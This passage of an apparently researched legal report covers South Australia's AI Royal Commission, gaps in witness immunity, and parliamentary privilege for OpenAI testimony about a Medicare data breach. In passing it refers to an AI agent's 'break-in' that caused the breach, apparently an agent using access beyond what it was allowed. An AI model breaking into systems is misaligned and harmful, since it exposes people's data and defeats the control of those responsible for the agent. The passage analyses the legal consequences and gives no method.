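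Information Age's *South Australia names AI Royal Commission panel* (2026) reports that the commission's broad terms of reference cover economic growth, education, regulation, public services, and how to capture AI's social benefits while protecting people from its risks. They exclude infrastructure such as data centres. The state expects to spend up to $3 million, and the final report is due by 1 July 2027.

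The South Australian Government's announcement, *Royal Commission to examine artificial intelligence*, said that the inquiry should propose policy and not look back at events "from a judicial or legal perspective". The commission plans to gather evidence mainly through submissions, surveys, community forums and industry roundtables. Those methods suit questions about schools and jobs but would be a poor way to find out who approved a restart.

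The commission has stronger powers. Law Handbook's *What is a royal commission?* explains that commissions under the state's Royal Commissions Act 1917 can compel witnesses and documents, and fine or imprison people who do not comply. But they cannot go beyond their terms of reference. The commissioners could perhaps ask a developer about an incident to learn how South Australia should use AI safely, but a full investigation of the Medicare breach would be hard to justify under those terms. The state may also be reluctant to widen the terms because it has a memorandum of understanding with OpenAI to attract investment and develop AI skills.

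South Australia's immunity also might not keep a witness's answers out of federal cases, and the hacking offences that best fit an agent's break-in are federal. During Queensland's Fitzgerald inquiry, the federal Parliament added section 7D to its own Royal Commissions Act in case Queensland's immunity had the same gap. The section kept witnesses' answers out of federal criminal cases and out of civil cases that the federal government brought, but it applies only to that inquiry. An engineer who planned to admit anything to the South Australian commission would want Parliament to pass a similar section first.

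### Parliamentary privilege

The federal committee hearing on 6 October came closer to a test of compelled disclosure, although the companies attended voluntarily. The Queenslander's *AI giants fly in as safety, copyright debates heat up* (2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft sent representatives. Kwon made admissions that a claimant or regulator might want to use. Pearlman reports that OpenAI learned of the Medicare breach in August but did not notify the government until 10 September, when it emailed a publicly available address. Kwon told the committee that the company's response "was not good enough".

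Parliamentary privilege protects what witnesses tell a committee, so Kwon did not need section 6DD. Under the Parliamentary Privileges Act 1987, nobody may use this evidence in an Australian court to prove a fact, attack a person's honesty or invite any other inference. The rule covers voluntary as well as compelled evidence, including written submissions. It also applies whoever the defendant is, so it protects OpenAI as well as Kwon, whereas section 6DD would protect only Kwon.

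The privilege also restricts royal commissions, which the 1987 Act treats as tribunals. If the government later set up a commission into the Medicare breach, counsel could not use Kwon's evidence to show that another OpenAI witness was lying. They would have to summon Kwon and question him again, if he returned to Australia.

But the privilege, like section 6DD, does not cover evidence derived from the testimony. A claimant could not rely on Kwon's statement that OpenAI knew about the breach in August, but could demand and use the internal messages from that month. The privilege also covers only the parliamentary proceedings, so it does not protect what Kwon said when he spoke briefly to journalists before he testified.

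An American executive who testifies voluntarily in Sydney may have broad protection in Australia but almost none in the United States. An American court would not have to apply the Australian privilege. Kwon had volunteered to appear, so *Allen* would give him little help if American prosecutors wanted to use his evidence against him. A claimant in California could also offer his statements as OpenAI's own admissions.
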